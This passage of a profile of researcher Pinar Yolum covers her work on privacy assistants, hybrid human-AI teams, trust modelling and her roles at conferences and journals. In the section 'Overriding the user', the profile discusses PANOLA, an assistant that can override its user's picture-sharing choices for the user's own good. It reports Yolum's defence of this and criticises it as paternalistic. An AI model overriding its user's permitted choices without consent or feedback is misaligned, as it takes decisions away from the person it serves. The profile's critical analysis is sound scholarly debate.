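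Users can reduce that work by labelling some pictures themselves. For the three people who had labelled the most, training on their own labels cut the share above the 0.7 threshold from 30–34% to 19–22%. Training on other people's labels left it at 27–34%. A user can also set PURE to treat exposing a private picture as ten times worse than hiding a public one. With this setting, it correctly identified 91% of private pictures, up from 86%, and 89% of public ones, down from 92%.

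The comparison with other methods is less clear-cut. PURE separated safe from risky cases better than a standard network. But when PURE and an ensemble of five networks left the same share of pictures for the user to decide, PURE did better on both private and public pictures only when that share exceeded 70%, which few users would tolerate.

The accuracy figures also leave out what the user does with the pictures the assistant hands back. If people misjudge the hard cases too, the user and assistant together gain less than the table suggests. The labels came from strangers rather than the people who posted the photos, and PURE doesn't consider who will see a picture.

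*PEAK* (2023) adds explanations, using a picture's topics to show why it received its label. Its predictions can also decide some of the cases that PURE would otherwise hand back to the user. Yolum says that participants in the group's experiments found the explanations useful.

### Giving way over group pictures

PURE assumes that a picture belongs to one person. *PACCART* (Di Scala and Yolum, 2023) deals with group pictures, using an agent that argues like those in PriArg but reveals less about its user. The agent can choose the shortest sufficient argument, and it sorts its information into levels, from least to most sensitive. When it runs out of arguments at one level, it either opens the next or concedes. If an agent with four levels has a 75% chance of opening each new one, and runs out of arguments at every earlier level, it has a 42% chance (0.75³) of opening the most sensitive level.

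Di Scala and Yolum matched these settings to five types of user, who differ in how much they know and care about privacy. They then simulated disputes between the users' agents. An agent without the settings won 18.5% of its disputes and concealed 66% of its information, and the average of these two figures is about 42%. For all five matched agents, the average was between 60% and 70%. The agent for the most privacy-minded users concealed the most information and won the fewest disputes.

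They then described the agent to 105 people in a survey. On a scale of 1 to 5, trust averaged 2.86 for the basic version and 3.47 for the full version. When they asked about the basic version again at the end, its rating had fallen to 2.36, although it had not changed. Comparison affects these ratings, and may explain some of the full version's higher rating. The respondents also rated the agent from a description, without having used it.

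In *Analyzing Privacy Dynamics within Groups using Gamified Auctions*, Aydin, Ulusoy and colleagues (2025) studied how people decide whether to share a group picture. Forty people photographed themselves imitating 16 emojis and rated how likely they were to share each photo. The researchers put each photo into a grid with three other people, like a screenshot of an online meeting. The participant then voted on whether to share the group picture and backed the vote with a bid of 1 to 20 credits from a limited budget. Three programs voted and bid for the others, and the side with the higher total bid won. Before the final count, the participant saw the others' votes, but not their bids, and could change both vote and bid.

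Participants seldom switched sides when they were winning. They were winning after the first vote in 453 of the 640 rounds, and they switched in only 7 of those. In 101 of the rounds where they kept their vote, most of the group disagreed with them. They switched in 45 of the 187 rounds in which they were losing. Switches from sharing to not sharing were more than twice as common as the reverse (36 against 16), so some participants accommodated others who wanted privacy.

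The rewards may explain part of this stubbornness. Each picture on which a participant won both rounds earned lottery tickets for a €20 voucher, so anyone who gave up a winning vote out of consideration usually missed out on tickets. Most participants were highly educated, and the researchers had recruited them through internal mailing lists and personal contacts. Still, the results pose a problem for "Fair enough", because an assistant that copies its user faithfully may also copy the refusal to give way.

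### Overriding the user

The hardest of the five phrases is "With all due respect". Yolum's example is PANOLA, an assistant she and Onuralp Ulusoy published in 2022. It bids for its user in auctions over group pictures. She imagines a user who neither knows nor cares much about privacy, and asks whether the assistant should be just as careless. PANOLA also learns from other people's assistants, and when its user's choices differ from theirs, it can override the user to protect the user's privacy.

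If it does this for the user's own good, it is being paternalistic. A refusal that protects someone else, such as declining to post a humiliating picture of a colleague, is not paternalistic, and group pictures often involve other people in this way. But Yolum defends the override as protection for the user, which conflicts with her own account of privacy. In the same lecture she says that one person is happy to share what another finds private. Somebody who posts about an illness to help other patients may be departing from the norm on purpose, and an assistant cannot distinguish that from carelessness by comparing the post with what others do.

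The majority's choices are also unreliable. Participants in the auction study voted in both rounds to share the group picture in 57 of the 223 cases where they had rated a photo "very unlikely" to be shared, so an assistant that learns from such choices may learn other people's lapses.

There are also arguments for letting the assistant override its user. If it wrongly holds back a picture, the user can still post it later, but nobody can reliably recall a picture that has spread. People may also want this protection and choose it in advance, much as PURE's users choose their own threshold. An override is much easier to defend if the user agreed to it beforehand, learns the reason and can reverse it. Di Scala and Yolum note that PANOLA gives its user no feedback, so it fails the second condition.

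She has since studied consent as a subject in its own right. The online bibliography *Pinar Yolum* lists a 2025 AAMAS paper, "Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy".

### What makes a good team

Many of these questions depend on how a person and an assistant divide the work, which is the Hybrid Intelligence Centre's main subject. *Toward a Quality Model for Hybrid Intelligence Teams* (Dell’Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues, 2024) asks whether the standards for good human teams also suit teams that include AI. It starts from the Team Diagnostic Survey, an established questionnaire that covers 22 properties of human teams. Researchers in the field applied the questionnaire to four examples: people and robots in a warehouse, a viewer with Netflix, a scholar with an AI research assistant, and a shepherd with dogs.

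They recommend seven attributes for judging such a team:

- boundedness: it is clear who belongs to the team and in what role;
- interdependence: the members need one another;
- competency: their skills together cover the task;
- purposefulness: the goal is clear and matters;
- initiative: members can act on their own;
- normativity: members know the team's norms and adjust to them;
- effectiveness: the work is good, the team improves and its members are satisfied.

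The team of a shepherd and dogs scored 4.4 out of 5 on interdependence, while the three teams with AI scored between 2.0 and 2.8. Participants remarked that the AI depended entirely on the people, who could do their jobs without it. The participants also struggled to apply ideas such as effort, reward and coaching to software.

Fifty researchers began the study and 15 finished it. Each answered questions on a third of the properties, so a report that 60% found a property important means three people did. Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2026), in *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams*, followed up with competitions in which participants used the model to develop and analyse uses of hybrid intelligence. They collected 48 scenarios and concluded that the attributes are relevant. The scenarios support this conclusion only modestly, because participants had the attributes in front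 of them as they worked.

*Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell’Anna and colleagues, 2026) presents guidelines for teams of people and agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The guidelines draw on a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 studies. Ten more experts then tried them, and the results suggest that they can help workplace teams avoid common collaboration problems.

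### Modelling a colleague's trust

An agent that works with people should also notice when they stop trusting it. *TOMA* (Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a computational theory of mind, a model of what another person or agent believes, wants or feels. Tracking every belief soon becomes unmanageable, so the agent condenses many beliefs into a few broad concepts such as trust.

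They write this in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. K_A(p) means that agent A knows p, and B_A(p) means that A believes p. Knowledge must be true, while a belief may be false. In their example an AI doctor, A, works with a human doctor, D:

1. K_A(D is a doctor).
2. K_A(A and D are working together on a medical case).
3. B_A(if both of these hold, A trusts D).
4. Whatever A knows, A also believes, and A believes what follows from its beliefs. Therefore B_A(A trusts D).

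This lets A act after very little contact, whereas methods that learn trust from data usually need a long history. A second rule covers D's trust in A, which may depend on different things. If A believes that D believes that A is a doctor, communicates well and has good medical abilities, A concludes that D trusts it. If D doesn't trust A because D doesn't know what A can do, A can demonstrate its abilities.

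The drawback of this shortcut is that while A trusts D, it can settle a disagreement by simply accepting D's diagnosis, even though a second doctor is most useful when the first one is wrong. A job title is also weak evidence that a particular diagnosis is right. Erdogan and colleagues include actions for arguing a diagnosis or calling in another doctor, and they acknowledge that such concepts can oversimplify.

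They support the method with worked examples from medicine. A related short paper, *Computational Theory of Mind with Abstractions for Effective Human-Agent Collaboration* (Erdogan, Verbrugge and Yolum, 2024), tested the approach in simulations. A trial with real doctors would be needed to show whether the rules match how doctors come to trust a colleague.

*Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) states that even the most capable AI systems struggle to apply this kind of reasoning beyond specific situations, and that people may also depend on experience of the situation at hand. TOMA's reasoning is general, but someone still has to supply the rules for each role and setting, or the data to learn them from. Yolum's group has since applied theory of mind to conflicts between values, in another 2025 AAMAS paper.

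### Who should build it

Yolum also argues for a larger public role in AI. In *"I don't know," says the trustworthy algorithm*, Utrecht University's report on her lecture, she says that industry pays for most computer science and has little interest in helping people withhold their data, so she wants more public money for such research. In *AI as a reliable companion*, an undated Utrecht University interview, she argues for taking AI away from Big Tech and housing it with governments. She proposes a right to AI, like the right to education, and a Ministry for AI.

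Public ownership would change the incentives, but one of the examples of AI gone wrong in her own lecture suggests caution. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the government falsely accused many parents with immigrant backgrounds of fraud, allegedly with the help of an AI system.

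## Conference, journal and foundation roles

Yolum has held many posts in which she helps decide what her field publishes and funds. Most are at AAMAS, the field's main conference. AAMAS began in 2002 as a merger of three events: the Autonomous Agents conference, a conference on multi-agent systems, and a workshop on agent theories, architectures and languages. Yolum lists papers at two of them in the year before the merger, including *Commitment Machines* at the workshop.

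### How AAMAS chooses its papers and its board

In computer science a full conference paper counts as a finished publication, so the people who select papers have a good deal of influence. Endriss and Nowé, the program chairs for 2021, explained who does what in a guide for authors and reviewers:

- Program committee members write the reviews. There were 604 of them that year.
- Senior program committee members each oversee a batch of papers. They check the reviews, find replacements for missing ones, and write a meta-review that explains the decision to the authors.
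- Area chairs recommend which papers in one subject area to accept.
- Program chairs make the final decision. They also deal with conflicts of interest and suspected misconduct.

The program chairs' final say matters most for borderline papers. Endriss and Nowé estimated that the right decision isn't entirely obvious for around half of submissions. They warned senior members that they might reverse a member's slight preference after comparing a paper with borderline cases from other batches.

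General chairs head the organising committee and are responsible for the whole event. Other members look after money, sponsors, workshops and the venue.

AAMAS tries not to let anyone serve as a senior member or area chair for more than two years in a row. This gives younger researchers a turn and keeps experienced ones writing reviews. New rules in the *Reviewer Guidelines* for AAMAS 2027 allow reviewers to polish their wording with AI tools, but not to give those tools a confidential paper or have them write the evaluation.

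The IFAAMAS foundation sponsors the AAMAS conference, gives annual awards and pays for student scholarships, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Professor Michael Winikoff re-elected onto the IFAAMAS board of directors*. Its board therefore deals with the conference as an institution, while the program chairs make the final decisions on papers.

The board has 27 members with six-year terms, and IFAAMAS replaces a third of them every two years. A candidate needs a nomination from a serving board member or the support of two eligible voters. According to IFAAMAS, only people who attended at least two of the previous four AAMAS conferences may vote or stand. This rule keeps the vote among active members of the community, but it also excludes researchers who can't afford to travel.

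### Her record at AAMAS

Utrecht University gives the dates of her posts up to 2019, and AAMAS (2026) adds the most recent one:

- 2010–2016: member of the IFAAMAS board.
- 2010, 2012–2014, 2016 and 2017: senior program committee.
- 2011: program co-chair, Taipei.
- 2015: general co-chair, Istanbul.
- 2018 and 2019: area chair.
- 2026: senior program committee.

She held senior committee or area chair posts at AAMAS for four consecutive years from 2016, twice the limit. Endriss and Nowé admit that the conference has sometimes failed to keep to this limit, mostly because of poor record-keeping. The limit also may not have applied throughout her terms.

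In *Results of the Election for the IFAAMAS Board of Directors*, Bordini (2016) described that year's election as the fifth in a series held every two years, so Yolum joined the board at the second election. She is the only person with a Turkish affiliation in IFAAMAS's published list of past and present members.

### Taipei and Istanbul

She worked at Boğaziçi University when she chaired both conferences. The figures below come from the prefaces to the proceedings, AAMAS (2011) and AAMAS (2015). The 2011 percentages are calculated from the counts.

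| | 2011, Taipei | 2015, Istanbul |
|---|---|---|
| Yolum's post | program co-chair, with Kagan Tumer | general co-chair, with Gerhard Weiss |
| Submissions | 575 | 670 |
| Accepted as full papers | 126 (22%) | 167 (25%) |
| Accepted as two-page abstracts | 123 (21%) | 147 (22%) |
| Submissions with a student as first author | 338 (59%) | 395 (59%) |

Yolum had more power over paper selection at AAMAS in Taipei than at any other conference. AAMAS had no area chairs that year, only 78 senior members and the chairs of three special tracks, for robotics, virtual agents and innovative applications. Tumer and Yolum made the final decisions on all 575 submissions, with the agreement of the track chairs for papers in the special tracks.

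The chairs didn't announce a rule change in either preface, but by 2015 the special tracks' own chairs had gained the power to decide which of their papers to accept, after consulting the program chairs, Rafael Bordini and Edith Elkind. A fourth special track, Blue Sky Ideas, took short visionary papers. The chairs described the arrangement of tracks as in line with previous years, so the arrangement probably predated the Istanbul conference.

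The acceptance rate was higher in 2015, but Yolum was no longer responsible for choosing papers. AAMAS's *Conference Program* (2015) lists her as both general co-chair and local arrangements chair, and the welcome reception took place at Boğaziçi. Murat Şensoy, with whom she had studied how consumers choose services, managed the finances. The programme included 26 workshops and 8 tutorials.

In 2015, AAMAS accepted as full papers 108 of the 395 submissions with a student as first author (27%) and 59 of the other 275 (21%). Student-led papers may have done better because supervisors put their best joint work under a student's name.

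Acceptance rates varied even more by subject. A third of the submissions on economic paradigms (46 of 138) were accepted as full papers, compared with 6 of the 66 on agent-based simulation. Communication and argumentation, which covers some of Yolum's work, had only 22 submissions and 5 acceptances.

### Ten years of AAMAS

After Taipei, the four chairs edited an anniversary issue of *AI Magazine*. Their introduction, *Ten Years of Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* (Sonenberg, Stone and colleagues, 2012), described a broad and still growing field. Going by first keyword, the largest group of submissions for 2011 was on how agents form teams and coordinate, with 31. Game theory and distributed problem solving had 30 each, planning had 26, learning in multi-agent systems had 24, and trust and reputation had 17. No subject dominated, as these six groups together made up only about 27%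 of the submissions.

They argued that integration was what the research had in common. A single agent has to combine abilities such as planning, learning and quick reaction in order to act. In a multi-agent system, the result depends on how the abilities of several programs, robots or people fit together, whether they cooperate or compete.

The chairs commissioned seven articles to illustrate this, on practical applications, simulation, learning, distributed problem solving, robots, negotiation and logic. The article on applications covered security systems based on game theory that were already in use. In the negotiation article, Catholijn Jonker and three colleagues emphasized helping human negotiators more than replacing them, and hoped that mixed teams would one day outperform people. Yolum and Jonker later worked on such teams at the Hybrid Intelligence Centre.

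Yolum's biography in the issue lists her interests as trust, negotiation and commitments, but only negotiation had its own article. Sonenberg and colleagues called the collection one of many possible snapshots, and its contents depended on whom they invited.

The field's mix of topics has since changed. AAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026) gives approximate submission counts by area. Learning received 385, about a quarter of the total, and a new area for generative and agentic AI, which covers agents built on large language models, received 191. Coordination, organisations, institutions, norms and ethics received 53, or between 3% and 4%. In 2021 AAMAS placed trust and privacy under an earlier version of that heading. If it still does, Yolum's main subjects are a small part of a conference that has more than doubled in size since she chaired it in Taipei.

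### Journals

Yolum has served on the boards of four journals. An associate editor typically finds reviewers for a submission and recommends whether to publish it.

| Journal | Post | Since | Current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (JAAMAS) | associate editor | 2011 | yes, as of October 2025 |
| *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) | editorial board | 2012 | probably not |
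| *ACM Transactions on Internet Technology* | associate editor | 2018 | yes, as of October 2025 |
| *IEEE Internet Computing* | associate editor | 2019 | yes, as of October 2025 |

Yolum's biographies conflict on whether she is still on the JAIR board. Her Utrecht University staff page lists the post as "2012-present", and an undated biography in the university's *Academic staff* includes all four journals. But in the biography for her October 2025 keynote, Yolum names only the other three. The newest role on the staff page is from 2024, so the keynote biography is the better source, and she has probably left the JAIR board.

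### Building a research area

In 2016 Yolum co-organised a workshop on AI for privacy and security at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) with Natalia Criado, Özgür Kafalı, Nadin Kökciyan, Martin Rehak and Jose Such. Privacy was by then her main subject.

Kafalı and Kökciyan came from her group. At the Taipei conference, Criado had presented her doctoral research on how agents reason about norms under uncertainty, and Such had organised a workshop on tools for multi-agent systems, according to AAMAS's *Conference Program* (2011).

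Yolum and Berkant Kepez contributed a four-page paper to the workshop, with early results on learning privacy rules cooperatively in social networks. Two years later, all the organisers except Kökciyan edited a special issue of *ACM Transactions on Internet Technology* on AI for security and privacy. In 2017, the journal had already published a 22-page article on PriArg, the group's system for settling privacy disputes by argument.

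Yolum became an associate editor of the same journal in 2018. She followed a similar route at *IEEE Internet Computing*, where she edited a 2017 issue on agents for social media with Michael Huhns and became an associate editor in 2019.

Her group also benefited from these outlets. *ACM Transactions on Internet Technology* published its work on negotiating with points in 2018, its assistant PANOLA in 2022 and PURE in 2023. Journals normally assign an editor's own submissions to someone else, which removes the most direct conflict of interest. But it's easier to publish on a subject once a journal's editors have shown interest in it, and Yolum helped create that interest.

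It is harder to judge how much the area owes to her. By 2021 AAMAS listed privacy among its submission topics, but by then the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the use of Facebook data to influence voters had also given researchers a reason to work on it. The workshop and special issue show that she brought people together around the subject early, with two of her former students among the organisers.

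### Grants and recent posts

From 2018 to 2021, Yolum sat on an evaluation group for the Discovery Grants of Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC). These groups of researchers assess applications for long-term research programmes.

She has also served on the senior program committees of two general AI conferences, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (2016 to 2018) and ECAI (2014, 2016, 2018 and 2022). In 2024 she was program chair of the International Conference on Hybrid Human-AI Intelligence, which covers the same subject as the Hybrid Intelligence Centre.

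In 2026 she returned to the AAMAS senior committee as one of 113 members. The conference reviewed 1,359 papers and accepted 338, about a quarter, as full papers. If each paper had one senior member, each member handled about 12 papers on average, compared with about 7 in Taipei. She also served on the 2026 program committee of COIN, a workshop on coordination and norms in agent systems.

Yolum, Mireia Yurrita and three others won the AAMAS 2026 Best Paper Award for their guidelines for teams of people and language-model agents, according to Cyprus Conferences' *AAMAS 2026* (2026). AAMAS doesn't let committee members handle papers in which they have a conflict of interest.

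### Being in a minority

In her inaugural lecture, Yolum describes what it was like to do this work as a woman from Turkey. She begins with high school, when she trained for a place on the Turkish team for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. She was the only girl in a group of around 40. She was too scared to ask questions because she assumed the boys already knew the answers, but she made the team.

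She says that men, especially men from developed countries, have been the majority on every committee, editorial board and funding panel since. She is no longer afraid to speak up, but she thinks the system has to change.

The AAMAS committee lists partly support her account. Women held two of the four top posts in both 2011 (Yolum and Liz Sonenberg, in Taipei) and 2015 (Yolum and Edith Elkind, in Istanbul). But going by first names, only 11 of the 78 members of the senior committee that oversaw the reviews in 2011 were women.

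She has responded by helping people at the start of their careers. Since about 2012, she and her husband, Ilker, have run BolBilim, a platform that supports young Turkish academics. They have written many blog posts and made many YouTube videos for it. Through BolBilim she has met many new researchers, and she has made a point of mentoring the women among them. She gives no figures for its reach, but says many of the people she mentored are now pursuing academic careers around the world.
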